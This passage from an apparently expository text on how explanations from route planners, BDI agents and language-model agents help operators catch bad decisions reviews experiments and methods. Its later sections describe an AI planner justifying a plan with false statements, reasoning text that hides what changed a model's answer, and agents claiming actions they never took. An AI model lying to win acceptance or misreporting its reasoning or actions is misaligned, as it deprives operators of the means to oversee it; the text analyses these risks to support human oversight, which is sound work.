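The cleanest comparison between the experiments is among participants who saw no reasons, because only the map was intended to differ. When the map showed hazards on both routes, participants rejected 83% of the wrong recommendations instead of 46% (1.00 misses instead of 3.25), but they also rejected 31% of the sound ones instead of 7% (3.75 false alarms instead of 0.85).

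Much of this change came from participants objecting more readily, whether the recommendation was wrong or sound. Sensitivity, or *d*′, measures how well they told the two apart, and would be zero if they rejected both equally often. Calculated from the group averages, it was about 1.4 with the simpler map and 1.5 with the fuller one, almost no improvement. Among participants who saw reasons but not how old those reasons were, sensitivity was 2.2 with the simpler map and only 1.5 with the fuller one. These participants also made over two fewer correct decisions out of 18 with the fuller map.

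Surprisingly, people with more information made worse decisions. One likely explanation is that they also faced a harder problem. People using the simpler map had to work out whether a hazard was still there. The fuller map showed hazards on both routes, so people using it also had to decide whether fog on one was worse than a possible sniper on the other, and RoboLeader's weightings did not resolve that comparison.

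The dissertation that first reported these experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), concludes that participants with more information about their surroundings rejected more recommendations, whatever the display showed. That is a poor result if false alarms have serious consequences. In the convoy task, each false alarm kept the vehicles on a road they should have left. For the van, a designer might accept a few needless interventions to prevent a crash, but not to keep a parcel from arriving ten minutes late.

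If operators already know the conditions on the roads, adding reasons to the display may do little to reduce misses. The designer should look at what causes their false alarms, and may find that they need help comparing two imperfect routes. "Park Street: roadworks, 5 minutes. Main road: closed until 4:00" describes both routes in terms of time, while "High" and "Medium" leave the operator to guess what the agent was weighing.

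### Why one experiment would be better than two

Each experiment randomly assigned participants to a display, but not to a map, because the two maps belonged to separate experiments with separately recruited participants. Any difference between the two groups of recruits could therefore have affected the comparison between maps.

One such difference was in how prone participants were to complacency with machines, which a questionnaire measured before the missions on a scale from 16 to 80. The average score was 39.9 in the first experiment and 36.8 in the second, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Even before they saw the map, people in the second experiment may have been more inclined to check RoboLeader. This probably does not explain the whole drop in misses, since the scores did not predict performance in the first experiment.

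Scores on the same questionnaire cast some doubt on the finding that reasons had little effect in the second experiment. By chance, participants who saw reasons without the reasons' age scored 39.1 on average, while those who saw no reasons scored 35.0. In that experiment, people who scored four points higher made about one fewer correct decision out of 18. The reasons may have helped a little, with the benefit hidden because the people who saw them were more prone to complacency.

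The groups that saw reasons are also hard to compare across the two experiments, because the second changed the map and added RoboLeader's weightings to the explanation. If reasons helped less there, the cause could be the participants' extra knowledge, the longer messages or both.

A better design would recruit all the participants together and randomly assign each person to a map and a display. The researchers already had 120 participants in six groups of 20, so they could have tested directly whether extra knowledge changes the value of a reason without needing more people. The explanations would also have to treat the weightings in the same way for both maps.

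### Facts the operator doesn't know how to use

The age of the report was supposed to make participants think about how good the information was. In the first experiment, it more than doubled misses while raising trust, and both increases were significant.

Wright and colleagues conclude that showing the age of the report encouraged complacency in the second experiment too, but the evidence there is weak. Misses rose from 0.90 to 1.50, but not significantly, and false alarms fell by about the same amount, so the number of correct decisions stayed the same. The same participants spotted fewer threats on the cameras, 40 on average instead of 48, a difference that just missed significance. The extra information may have taken some of their attention.

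Wright and colleagues point out that they told participants what the time meant but not how to use it. An experienced soldier might know how long a bomb report stays reliable, but most of these participants would have had to guess. They may have treated the time as a reason for doubt, or as a sign that RoboLeader had considered the matter carefully.

An item that gives an expert the right amount of information can therefore give a newcomer too little. For the van, the display might show an experienced dispatcher "City report, 1:30" and a trainee "City report, 1:30: may be out of date". The designer could also give the trainee a short lesson on how quickly the city updates its reports. The shorter message should then be enough.

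### Teaching the rules or explaining each decision

If the operator doesn't know that the van puts punctuality above distance, a designer can teach her the rule before she starts work or explain it whenever it matters. The better choice depends partly on how often the rule applies. If it affects 20 messages an hour and each explanation adds five seconds, the explanations take 100 seconds an hour, and a ten-minute lesson would save time after six hours.

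However, a lesson can't show her which of several rules the van has just applied. If the van avoids tolls, floods and late deliveries, an operator who knows all three rules may still pick the wrong explanation for a turn. The message tells her which rule the van applied, but she needs to know the general rule to understand it.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) compared general rules with explanations of single cases. Her 40 participants worked with a simulated robot that was searching a burning office building for victims. The task involved decisions such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones itself, and passed the others to the participant, who could also take a decision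 over or hand it back.

For 20 participants, the robot explained the estimate in the current case, often with a chart of how much each factor had contributed. For the other 20, each message ended with a general rule, such as that the sensitivity was always below the robot's limit when there was a single victim, the smoke was spreading fast and the fire's location was known.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot's ability or morals, their satisfaction with the explanations, or how often they took over decisions. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. Pandeva also suggests that participants may have rated the robot highly because it behaved well, regardless of what it explained.

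Pandeva's experiment does not show whether operators should learn the rules in advance, because participants were shown the rules along with the decisions. It also does not show whether either explanation improved judgement, because Pandeva counted how often participants disagreed with the robot but not how often they were right to. In addition, the explanations were about who should decide, and someone could understand that perfectly but still choose badly between the fire and the victim.

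A general rule can confuse someone about a single case. In one message, the robot asks the participant to decide because the sensitivity is above its limit, then adds that in conditions like these, the sensitivity is above the limit in only 31% of cases. The participant learns that this case is an exception but not why. The percentages came from trying out combinations of settings, so they also don't measure how often each situation would arise in real fires.

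Other studies disagree about which kind of explanation is better. Pandeva reports that Aechtner and colleagues found no sign that people with little knowledge of AI prefer explanations of single cases, while Sivaprasad and colleagues claim that explanations of the whole model are easier to understand and build more trust.

A direct test would need four groups: one given a lesson beforehand, one given an explanation of each decision, one given both and one given neither. Participants would have to judge both sound and wrong decisions, including some in which the van broke the rule taught in the lesson. Those cases matter because an operator who has learned that the van avoids closed roads can object when it drives towards one, even if the display gives no warning. An explanation of each decision can only help her while she is reading it, unless she works out the general rule for herself.

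Lessons also go out of date. If an update makes the van prioritize safety near schools over punctuality, an operator who remembers the old rule may object to a justified detour. The designer has to announce the change and should explain each affected decision until operators are used to it.

### Experience, ability and attitude

Participants whose map showed hazards on both routes had more information than the others, but they weren't experts. Everyone in the convoy experiments had about an hour and a half of training. An expert would also know which facts matter, which can be ignored and which tend to be wrong. It is therefore a guess that the agent's reasons would help experienced operators as little as they helped the participants with the fuller map.

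Experience of the task and experience of the agent can also have opposite effects on whether an operator catches the agent's mistakes. A veteran dispatcher may catch a bad route that a trainee would accept, but if she has watched the van handle a thousand closures correctly, she may have stopped checking its reports. If her experience is with an older version, she will be confidently wrong about the new one, like the operator who assumed that the van had confirmed the closure. Asking her to predict what the van will do next is therefore a better way to find out what she knows about it than counting her years of service.

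Wright and colleagues found some differences between people who had received the same training. In the first experiment, participants who were better at rotating objects in their heads made more correct decisions than the others when the display gave the reason for a recommendation, but not when it gave only the recommendation. In the second experiment, people less prone to complacency caught more wrong recommendations than the others when the display gave reasons, and about the same number when it didn't.

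The second experiment also hints that reasons may make the situation harder for some people to understand. Participants who were good at orienting themselves on a map understood it better with reasons than without, but those who were poor at this understood it less well with reasons. The second group may have struggled to combine the map, the commander's messages and RoboLeader's list.

These findings don't yet justify building separate displays. Each comparison within a display split its 20 participants into two small groups, and reasons did not help one kind of person significantly more than another in any of the tests. Wright and colleagues also examined many combinations of abilities and outcomes, so a few striking differences were likely to appear by chance.

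The findings do suggest a simpler precaution: if some operators find it hard to match a list of hazards with a map, the display can highlight each hazard on the map when it appears in the text. This would help people with poor spatial skills without requiring anyone to identify them, and would not harm the rest.

### Explanations adapted to the user

A system can also adapt its explanations to the reader. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis from Delft, tested one version of this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. He first used a questionnaire to find which types of explanation people ranked highest in the task's most important situations. Then 46 participants led a team that included a robot, which gave some of them explanations in the style that suited the team leader's role in each situation and gave the others explanations in a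 style picked at random.

Participants who received the adapted explanations trusted the robot more, found it easier to understand, were more satisfied with its explanations and felt it was more aware of them as users. Kap could not show the same gain in team performance or situation awareness.

The random explanations were a weak baseline. A robot that keeps changing its style for no reason may annoy people, and any sensible fixed style might have done better. Everyone in the experiment also played the same role, so the robot had no differences between users to adapt to. To find out whether tailoring is worth the effort, a designer should compare the adapted display with the best single display she could give everyone.

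Other work on personalised explanations also emphasises what users like. In a 2023 study, Verhagen and colleagues adapted explanations to users' trust, workload and performance. Pandeva reports that they linked better-fitted explanations to higher satisfaction and trust. Users' attitudes may matter as well as their knowledge, as they did for the more distrustful passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study, but a distrustful passenger should not necessarily get more reassurance. If she distrusts the car because it brakes late, reassuring her could make her judgement worse.

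Adapting to trust is therefore riskier than adapting to knowledge. The designer can instead make the system respond to the kind of error an operator makes. If she often rejects sound detours because she has not heard about closures, the system should show closures earlier. If she often accepts routes based on old maps, it should show the map's date more prominently. The system can learn which errors she tends to make only from decisions that somebody has checked afterwards.

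### Ways to vary the detail

The simplest way to fit a display to different operators is to give each role a fixed profile. Dispatchers might see the van's priorities, because they already know the roads, while technicians see the road conditions. Everyone in a role gets the same screen, so the designer can test it properly and colleagues can discuss what they see. A fixed profile also doesn't require estimating what each operator knows at a given moment.

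Fixed profiles fail when an operator's role doesn't reflect what she knows. A dispatcher on her first day gets the screen meant for someone who knows the city, and so does an experienced dispatcher covering a district she has never worked in. The designer can reduce this problem by basing the profile on answers to the two kinds of questions described earlier, asked separately for each district and software version. An operator could then get full road information for the north of the city and a shorter display for the south.

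Alternatively, the designer can let operators adjust the detail. They know when they are busy or unsure, and a button for more detail is easy to add. But the operator who thought the van had confirmed the closure would have chosen the short display and been misled by it. Operators may also reduce the detail during a rush and forget to restore it.

The deciding fact and its source should therefore stay on the screen at every setting. The operator can still choose how much background to see, such as the van's other options or how it weighs time against distance. The setting could return to normal at the start of each shift.

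The system can explain a lot at first and less as the operator learns. This suits the van's rules, which the operator can learn, but not closures, which are new each time. After a month, "Bridge closed, so taking the longer road to arrive on time" can be shortened to "Bridge closed", but the message should not disappear, because naming the hazard helped convoy participants who could already see it on the map.

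Fading works badly if the system measures learning by counting the explanations it has shown, because an operator may have closed 20 of them without reading any. Wang and colleagues' household robot, which stops explaining an action once it has explained it, would have this problem. A better system would shorten an explanation only after the operator has correctly predicted several decisions of that kind, including at least one in which the van made a mistake. Without that one, she might have learned only that the van is usually right.

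The operator can also forget what she has learned, especially about rare events. If she last saw the van respond to a flood in spring, she may need the full explanation again in autumn. The system should restore it after a long absence, after a software update changes the rule, and after she misjudges that kind of decision. Updates are the easiest to overlook, because the short message will look the same and she will read it according to the old rule.

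Some systems compute each explanation from an estimate of what the operator believes, but any estimate can be wrong. A sensible starting point for the van is a fixed profile for each role. The display would always show the deciding fact and its source, and would cut back only the explanation of general rules as the operator gains practice. If the system overestimates what an operator knows, she loses a reminder of how the van decides, but she can still see that the van has the bridge recorded as closed.

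## Producing the explanation from the agent's decision process

In the examples so far, someone has already chosen the message "Bridge closed". A working display has to produce that message itself within seconds of the decision. How it can do this depends on how the agent decides. A planner is the easiest case because it works out its route from an explicit list of facts, rules and costs. Software can compare this list with what the operator believes and show her the differences that matter.

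Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this process model reconciliation. The agent looks for the smallest set of corrections to the operator's model of the task that would make the agent's plan the best one under the corrected model.

### A route that looks like the worst of three

Suppose three routes lead to the customer, and the van takes B.

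| Route | What the operator believes | What the van has on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | Closed |
| B | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |
| C | 12 minutes | 18 minutes, because of mud |

Route B looks like the worst of the three to the operator, so she needs two facts to understand why the van took it. If she learns only that A is closed, she will think C is best, because she expects C to take 12 minutes and B to take 14. Learning only that C is muddy and takes 18 minutes would leave her wondering why the van didn't take A. She doesn't need to know that B actually takes 13 minutes, because it is faster than C at either 13 or 14.

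An operator who drove past the mud this morning needs only the message "A is closed". If the system wrongly treats another operator as knowing about the mud, it will send her the same message. The message is true, but B will still look wrong to her, and she may redirect the van to C, which takes five minutes longer.

The formal definition covers any planning problem. A model *M* consists of the available actions, the starting state and the goal, and each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in that model, and is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal. *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan. If *M*ₐ is the agent's model and *M*ₒ the operator's, the agent starts with a plan that is the best by its own lights:

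*C*(π, *M*ₐ) = *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*ₐ)

A complete explanation is a set of changes *E* that turns *M*ₒ into a new model *M*′ in which the same plan is also the best:

*C*(π, *M*′) = *C*ₘᵢₙ(*M*′)

Each change must bring the operator's model closer to the agent's, so the agent can tell her only things that are true in its own model. The minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest changes. After the agent tells her "A is closed", route B has a cost of 14 in her model and the lowest-cost route has a cost of 12, so the explanation is incomplete. Adding "C is muddy" raises the lowest cost to 14, equal to route B's, so the explanation is complete.

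A change can correct a rule as well as a fact about the roads. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a wasted step. The explanation is a single precondition, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. For the van, the missing item might also be the penalty it assigns to a late delivery.

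### More and less complete explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues compare the minimal explanation with simpler and stricter kinds. The last column applies each kind to the three routes.

| Kind of explanation | What it contains | For route B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns the actions in the plan | "B takes 13 minutes" |
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | All three corrections |
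| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan best | "A is closed, C is muddy" |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that make the plan best and keep it best whatever else she learns from the agent's model | "A is closed, C is muddy" |

The operator already accepts that route B leads to the customer but doesn't understand why it is better than the other routes, so the plan patch is useless here. Many designers would probably still start with it, because it is the easiest to compute and a display about route B would naturally describe route B.

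The two minimal kinds can differ when the operator has other mistaken beliefs that don't matter yet. Suppose she thinks route D is closed and would take 11 minutes if it were open. It has actually reopened, but roadworks make it take 20. The first kind of explanation can leave out D, because she isn't considering it. If she hears an hour later that D is open, B will look wrong again. A monotonic explanation would have included the roadworks from the start.

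That extra fact is worth showing if the operator is likely to hear about D while the van is still on the road, so it probably isn't worth showing on a ten-minute trip. Minimal explanations also leave her with the false belief that B takes 14 minutes, which is harmless on this trip but may mislead her when she later compares B with another road. The training and the fuller messages for newcomers have to correct such beliefs.

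### How the search works

To find a minimal explanation, the program starts from the operator's model and makes one correction at a time, trying all the smaller sets of corrections before any larger one. After each change it checks whether the agent's plan is now the best. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern either the agent's plan or the plan that currently looks best. In the example, A looks best at the start, so the program tries the facts about A and B. Once it has marked A as closed, C looks best, so it tries the facts about C and finds the mud.

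To find a monotonic explanation, the program works in the other direction, starting from the agent's model and restoring as many of the operator's mistaken beliefs as it can while the plan remains optimal. The explanation consists of the corrections that are left.

Either search can be slow, because each check requires solving a planning problem and the number of possible sets doubles with every difference between the models. Ten differences give 1,024 sets. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search for minimal explanations on four problems about stacking blocks. With three differences it took between 2 and 19 seconds, and with ten it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. Computers have become faster since 2017, but the number of sets still doubles with each added difference.

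The saving in length also varied. In the main block-stacking tests, the minimal explanation contained two or three of the ten differences. In a problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, it contained four or five of the five, so it was little or no shorter than the full list.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a test that takes less computation. It accepts an explanation if, in the new model, the agent's plan works, every step contributes something, and either the plan has a lower cost than before or the plan the operator expected no longer works. On two of the package problems, this cut the search from about 100 seconds to 36, but it returned three facts where a complete explanation needed five. In the route example, "A is closed" passes this test because B works and the route the operator expected doesn't, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't choose C.

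Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) compute explanations with formal logic, and report that this is faster than the earlier search when the explanation is long or the plan is short. The van's designer may not need either method, because with three candidate routes and three differences there are only eight possible messages, counting silence, and a program can quickly try them all. The computationally demanding search is for agents whose plans have many interlocking steps.

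### What people did with these explanations

In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people in an invented search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, but its commander outside had the old one.

In the first study, 22 students played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify 12 planned paths. When the instructions set no limit, most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. When the instructions asked for as little information as possible, most were minimal explanations of the kind the algorithm finds. The students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and several added written comparisons of path costs.

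In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a path and had to say whether it was the best one or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 if they asked for an explanation. Those who asked mostly judged correctly. Some received plan patches that showed only that the path would work, and they could generally tell that these didn't prove it was the best.

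This is encouraging, but the task left out the errors that matter most. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible path, yet every path in the game could be carried out. The study therefore can't show whether a reconciliation explanation helps anyone catch a bad plan. The game also put the commander's map on the screen, so the system had an exact record of what the "operator" believed, which it would seldom have at work.

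The same study tested an alternative to explaining, in which the robot does what the commander expects. The robot's own best paths had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Paths that looked best on the commander's map needed no explanation but cost 16. A compromise cost 8.5 and needed one fact. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the path was the best on their own map, perhaps because they weren't sure of their judgement.

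A van could sensibly take the road its operator expects when that adds only a minute, but not when the road is closed. Taking the expected road can also hide a disagreement, since an operator who always sees the route she expected never learns that the van's information differs from hers.

The format of the explanation may also matter. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, gave people a wrong description of a package-delivery problem and asked them to make a plan, then showed them what was wrong with the description. One group read the corrections as text, while the other also saw them highlighted on a diagram of the plan and a map of the trucks and aeroplanes. Among the 169 people in the analysis, the diagram group correctly answered 5.40 of seven comprehension questions on average, compared with 4.76 for the text group. In the diagram group, 70% then repaired their plans successfully,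 compared with 63% of the text group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comprehension result was statistically significant, although the paper reports that test for 193 people rather than 169. Even if the result is correct, it shows that people understood the correction better, but it doesn't show whether they acted on it better. For the van, the equivalent would be to show the map next to the words, with A crossed out and the muddy stretch of C shaded.

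### When the system can't be sure what she believes

The operator's model, *M*ₒ, exists only as the system's estimate. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, replace the single estimate with a set of possible models, each with a probability. They define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it works:

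*R*(*E*) = sum of *P*(*M*) over every possible model *M* in which *E* makes the plan best

Suppose the system is 70% sure that the operator knows about the mud, and sure about the rest of what she knows. The explanation "A is closed" then has a robustness of 0.7, and "A is closed, C is muddy" has a robustness of 1. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation with a robustness of 1 conformant, because it works whatever she believes.

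The shorter message saves her perhaps two seconds of reading. But if she would redirect the van whenever C looked better, it also creates a 30% chance of losing five minutes, an average loss of 90 seconds, so the system should mention the mud.

It could instead ask her, "Have you seen the report about C?" and leave out the mud if she has. Sreedharan and colleagues describe explanations in which the system asks questions to narrow down what the person believes. This makes sense when one answer would spare her a long list, but here the question is as long as the fact, and she would also have to answer it.

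A system with no information about what its operator knows can assume she knows nothing. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (2017) describes a display that does this by running the reconciliation search against an empty user model. The search selects only the facts that support the plan being explained, which are far fewer than everything the planner knows. Every operator gets the same selection, so one who already knew about the mud reads one redundant line.

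All these methods also assume that the operator can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. That is reasonable when she has three routes to compare, but with 40 parcels and a charging stop, she could know every fact and still not see why the van's order is the best. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for people who find only a nearly optimal plan. A designer could also show the comparison, as in "B arrives 5 minutes sooner than C", so that she doesn't have to work it out.

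The other assumption is that the agent's model is right. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can explain only what it believes, and that a fuller dialogue might have to correct the agent. If A reopened ten minutes ago and the agent's model still has it closed, the explanation will include "A is closed". An operator who knows that A is open can at least dispute that statement.

### A false explanation can pass the same test

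The test for a complete explanation is only whether the plan looks best afterwards. In the route example, the false statement "B takes 9 minutes" passes this test and is shorter than the true explanation.

*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, describes a robot that takes a roundabout path to a swimming pool because rubble blocks the direct ones. The honest explanation has to mention rubble in two places, but the robot could justify the same path with one false statement, that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. The paper also points out that once false statements are allowed, the plan need not be the agent's best. A program could search for whatever would make the operator accept any plan.

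Ordinary model reconciliation prevents this by requiring every correction to move towards the agent's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a planner would break this rule only if someone programmed it to. Designers should therefore keep the rule as a fixed constraint and never score the search on acceptance or brevity alone. Storing the source of each displayed fact lets an auditor later check "A is closed" against the report the van received.

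### Answering "Why this and not that?"

When the household robot's owner asked why the birthday cake wasn't in the fridge, the fridge was the foil, researchers' term for the alternative a person asks about. A contrastive explanation compares the agent's decision with the foil. When an operator names a foil to a planning agent, the agent's plan only has to beat that foil in the operator's model, rather than every other plan.

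If she asks "Why not A?", the answer is "A is closed". This fully answers her question but leaves C looking better than B. If she then asks "Why not C?", she gets the other half of the explanation. This works well when she has time for two questions. She may not have time before a junction, so a message the van sends unprompted should cover every alternative she is likely to consider.

A planner can also answer the question by planning again. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats "Why not C?" as a temporary constraint that the user adds to the problem. The van would work out the best plan that uses C, and the display could then show the two results side by side, 18 minutes by C and 13 by B. The operator doesn't have to imagine what her suggestion would lead to. If she knows that something in the comparison is wrong, she can dispute that specific fact.

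Some explanations also tell the operator what would have to change for her own suggestion to work. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, a dissertation (Caglar, 2025), combines such "excuses" with model reconciliation. For the van, the message might be "A is closed until 4:00. If the parcel can wait until then, A is faster." In an experiment with 90 people, the excuse, the explanation and the combination differed significantly only in clarity and in how well people could act on the message. Being able to act on it matters most when the operator has information the van lacks, such as that the customer is out until 5:00.

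Many agents, including belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, don't search for an optimal plan. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world and a set of goals, and it commits to one of the ready-made ways of achieving each goal. Programmers usually lay these out as a tree, with a goal at the top, the options below it, and the steps of each option below that. Some options are available only under certain conditions, and the agent may prefer one option to another.

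Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which needs a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann, if she is in, or to a shop, if it has money. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked simply why it fetched its own card, it would give six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
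- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. It leaves out Ann and the shop because they explain why it wanted kitchen coffee, and it would have needed a card for that whichever one it used.

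Winikoff's method finds the point in the tree where the chosen action and the foil diverge. It keeps the beliefs and preferences that determined the choice at or below that point, and discards goals that both actions would have served. It also drops the conditions for earlier steps, assuming that the person would have asked about those steps if they had surprised her. When she names no foil, the method collects the answers for every action the agent could have taken instead.

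In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive explanations were much shorter than the full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same.

Winikoff then tested the answers on people and analysed responses from 104 of them. They read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none.

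People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full one for two others, and had no significant preference for the remaining two. Winikoff suspects the foil was wrong for one of the decisions where people preferred the full explanation. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. A reader who was wondering about the timing would have learned nothing useful. He proposes letting the user name the foil.

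The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did. On a five-point scale, the median trust scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The contrastive group was also more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six decisions. They felt that they understood it better in one, but one significant result in six separate tests is weak evidence. Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed, which may have affected the trust comparison.

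Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two decisions, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so this looks like a rise in false alarms. He suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off. Another possibility is that six reasons give a reader six things to question. That would be useful if some of the decisions were bad, but the experiment included no bad decisions, so it couldn't show this benefit.

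The shorter answers are promising for a designer mainly because they leave out what the operator didn't ask about. Their usefulness depends on how well the system guesses her question, but a display can avoid guessing by letting her tap the road she would have taken.

### When the agent has learned to decide

A great advantage of model reconciliation and BDI explanations is that the reasons on the screen come from the same data and rules that produced the decision. A neural network trained on millions of journeys has no list with the entry "A is closed". Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that learned systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. One remedy they describe is to train the machine to translate them into agreed terms. But this translation is also learned, and it can be wrong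 while the decision is right, or the other way round.

Agents built on language models write reasons for their decisions in plain English, and many now produce pages of reasoning before they act. This text may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that drove the decision.

Suppose a language-model dispatcher chooses between the three routes and writes "Taking B because A is closed and C is muddy". Both facts are true and B is the best route, but the model may have picked B because an earlier message in its input recommended it. The operator would be right to accept B this time. If a message later recommends a bad road, though, the model may pick that road and write a reason that sounds just as sensible.

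In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most of these cases, a person could not have learned from the reasoning what had changed the answer.

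However, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may write out more of its reasoning when the work is harder. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When its researchers gave models hints that took several steps to work out, the models nearly always wrote out the steps. A dispatcher that has to add up 30 delivery times may therefore reveal more in its reasoning than one that copies a suggestion.

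Both results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people can learn less about what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. A designer can't assume that reasoning text will become a better basis for a display as models improve.

She can test the reasons her own agent gives with the same kind of reruns that showed which facts change the van's decisions. Suppose the dispatcher says it avoided route C because of mud. If it still never takes C when she removes the mud and C would be fastest, the mud was probably not the reason. She should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the routes or a stray recommendation in an old email. If the choice changes and the written reason doesn't mention the detail she changed, the display shouldn't present that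 reason as an explanation.

These tests show how the agent usually behaves, but they can't certify the reason for one particular turn. For that turn, the designer can instead check the decision without relying on the model's account, by passing the dispatcher's choice to an ordinary route planner that uses the city's road data. If the planner also finds that B is the fastest, the display can show "Checked: A closed, C 18 minutes, B 13 minutes". The designer can use model reconciliation to pick the facts for this message too. The operator learns why B is a good route, which is what she needs to judge it, but the label should make clear that the check doesn't explain why the language model chose it.

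### What a display for a language-model agent can rely on

Language-model agents book travel, edit files, send messages and operate web browsers. Their displays usually show a plan and a running list of actions. Magentic-UI, a prototype that Microsoft Research released in 2025, lets the user edit the plan before the agent starts, watch what it does in the browser, and approve sensitive actions before they happen.

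Showing the plan lets the user correct it, but she may also accept it too readily. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agent could be useful when its plan was good and people helped carry it out. Plans that only seemed plausible could lead people to misplace their trust.

A language-model agent's plan is also a less reliable guide to its actions than a route planner's. A route planner's software executes the steps it has computed, but a language model chooses each action afresh after writing its plan, so it may depart from the plan without notifying the user. The display should compare the agent's actions with the plan the user approved and mark any that weren't in it.

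Some of what the display shows doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. The surrounding software can record it directly.

| What the display shows | Where it comes from | What the operator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software's record of what it passed to the model | The closure report was available when the model chose | Whether the model used it |
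| Actions | The log of the program that carried them out | The van received route B at 2:14 | Why the model sent it |
| Checked facts | A separate query to the original source | The city still lists A as closed | Whether the city is right |
| Stated reasons | Text written by the model | What the model gives as its reason | Whether that reason drove the choice |

A list of the agent's inputs is particularly useful for finding what it missed. If the customer's call about the deadline isn't in the list, the operator knows the agent can't have allowed for it. This is more reliable than searching the reasoning for the call, since the reasoning can leave out something the model did use. A list of 200 documents wouldn't help, so the display should put the ones that bear on the decision first, such as road reports and messages from the customer.

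The record of an action has to come from the program that executes it. If a dispatching agent writes "I have told the customer that the parcel will arrive at 3:20", the display should show the message that the mail server accepted, with its time and recipient. If there is no such message, the display should show "No message sent" in place of the agent's claim. For an action that the operator can't undo, the display can show the same line beforehand, with the exact text and a button to approve it.

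Facts need to be checked against a source outside the model, because asking the same model again whether A is closed may only repeat the mistake. Querying the city's road service is better, and the display should show when the service answered. When there is nothing to check against, as with the agent's guess that a customer is at home, the display can show "Not checked".

The display can still include the agent's stated reasons, because they sometimes reveal a false assumption that the operator can correct. "The customer needs this by 6:00" is worth reading even if the deadline didn't influence the route. A designer can put these reasons under a heading like "Agent's stated reason", below the log and the checked facts, so that the operator doesn't mistake them for a record of what happened.

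## Testing whether operators judge decisions better

A display can give the van's true reason for a turn and still leave the operator no better at spotting a bad route. To test whether it helps, the designer shows operators a mix of appropriate and wrong decisions, asks them to accept or object to each one, and counts how often they accept a wrong decision or object to an appropriate one. Mercado and colleagues' mission-planning experiment and the RoboLeader experiments did this. Many studies that asked people to rate explanations included no wrong decisions, so their results can't show whether a display helped people judge decisions or only reassured them.

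### Choosing the decisions

The designer might take 40 decisions from recordings or a simulator, 30 of them appropriate and 10 wrong. People who know the roads and the customers' instructions should judge beforehand which decisions are wrong, using all the information available to the van or the operator. They should not read the van's explanations, which might persuade them too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on whether used cars were overpriced, and had three car experts judge every price without seeing the advice.

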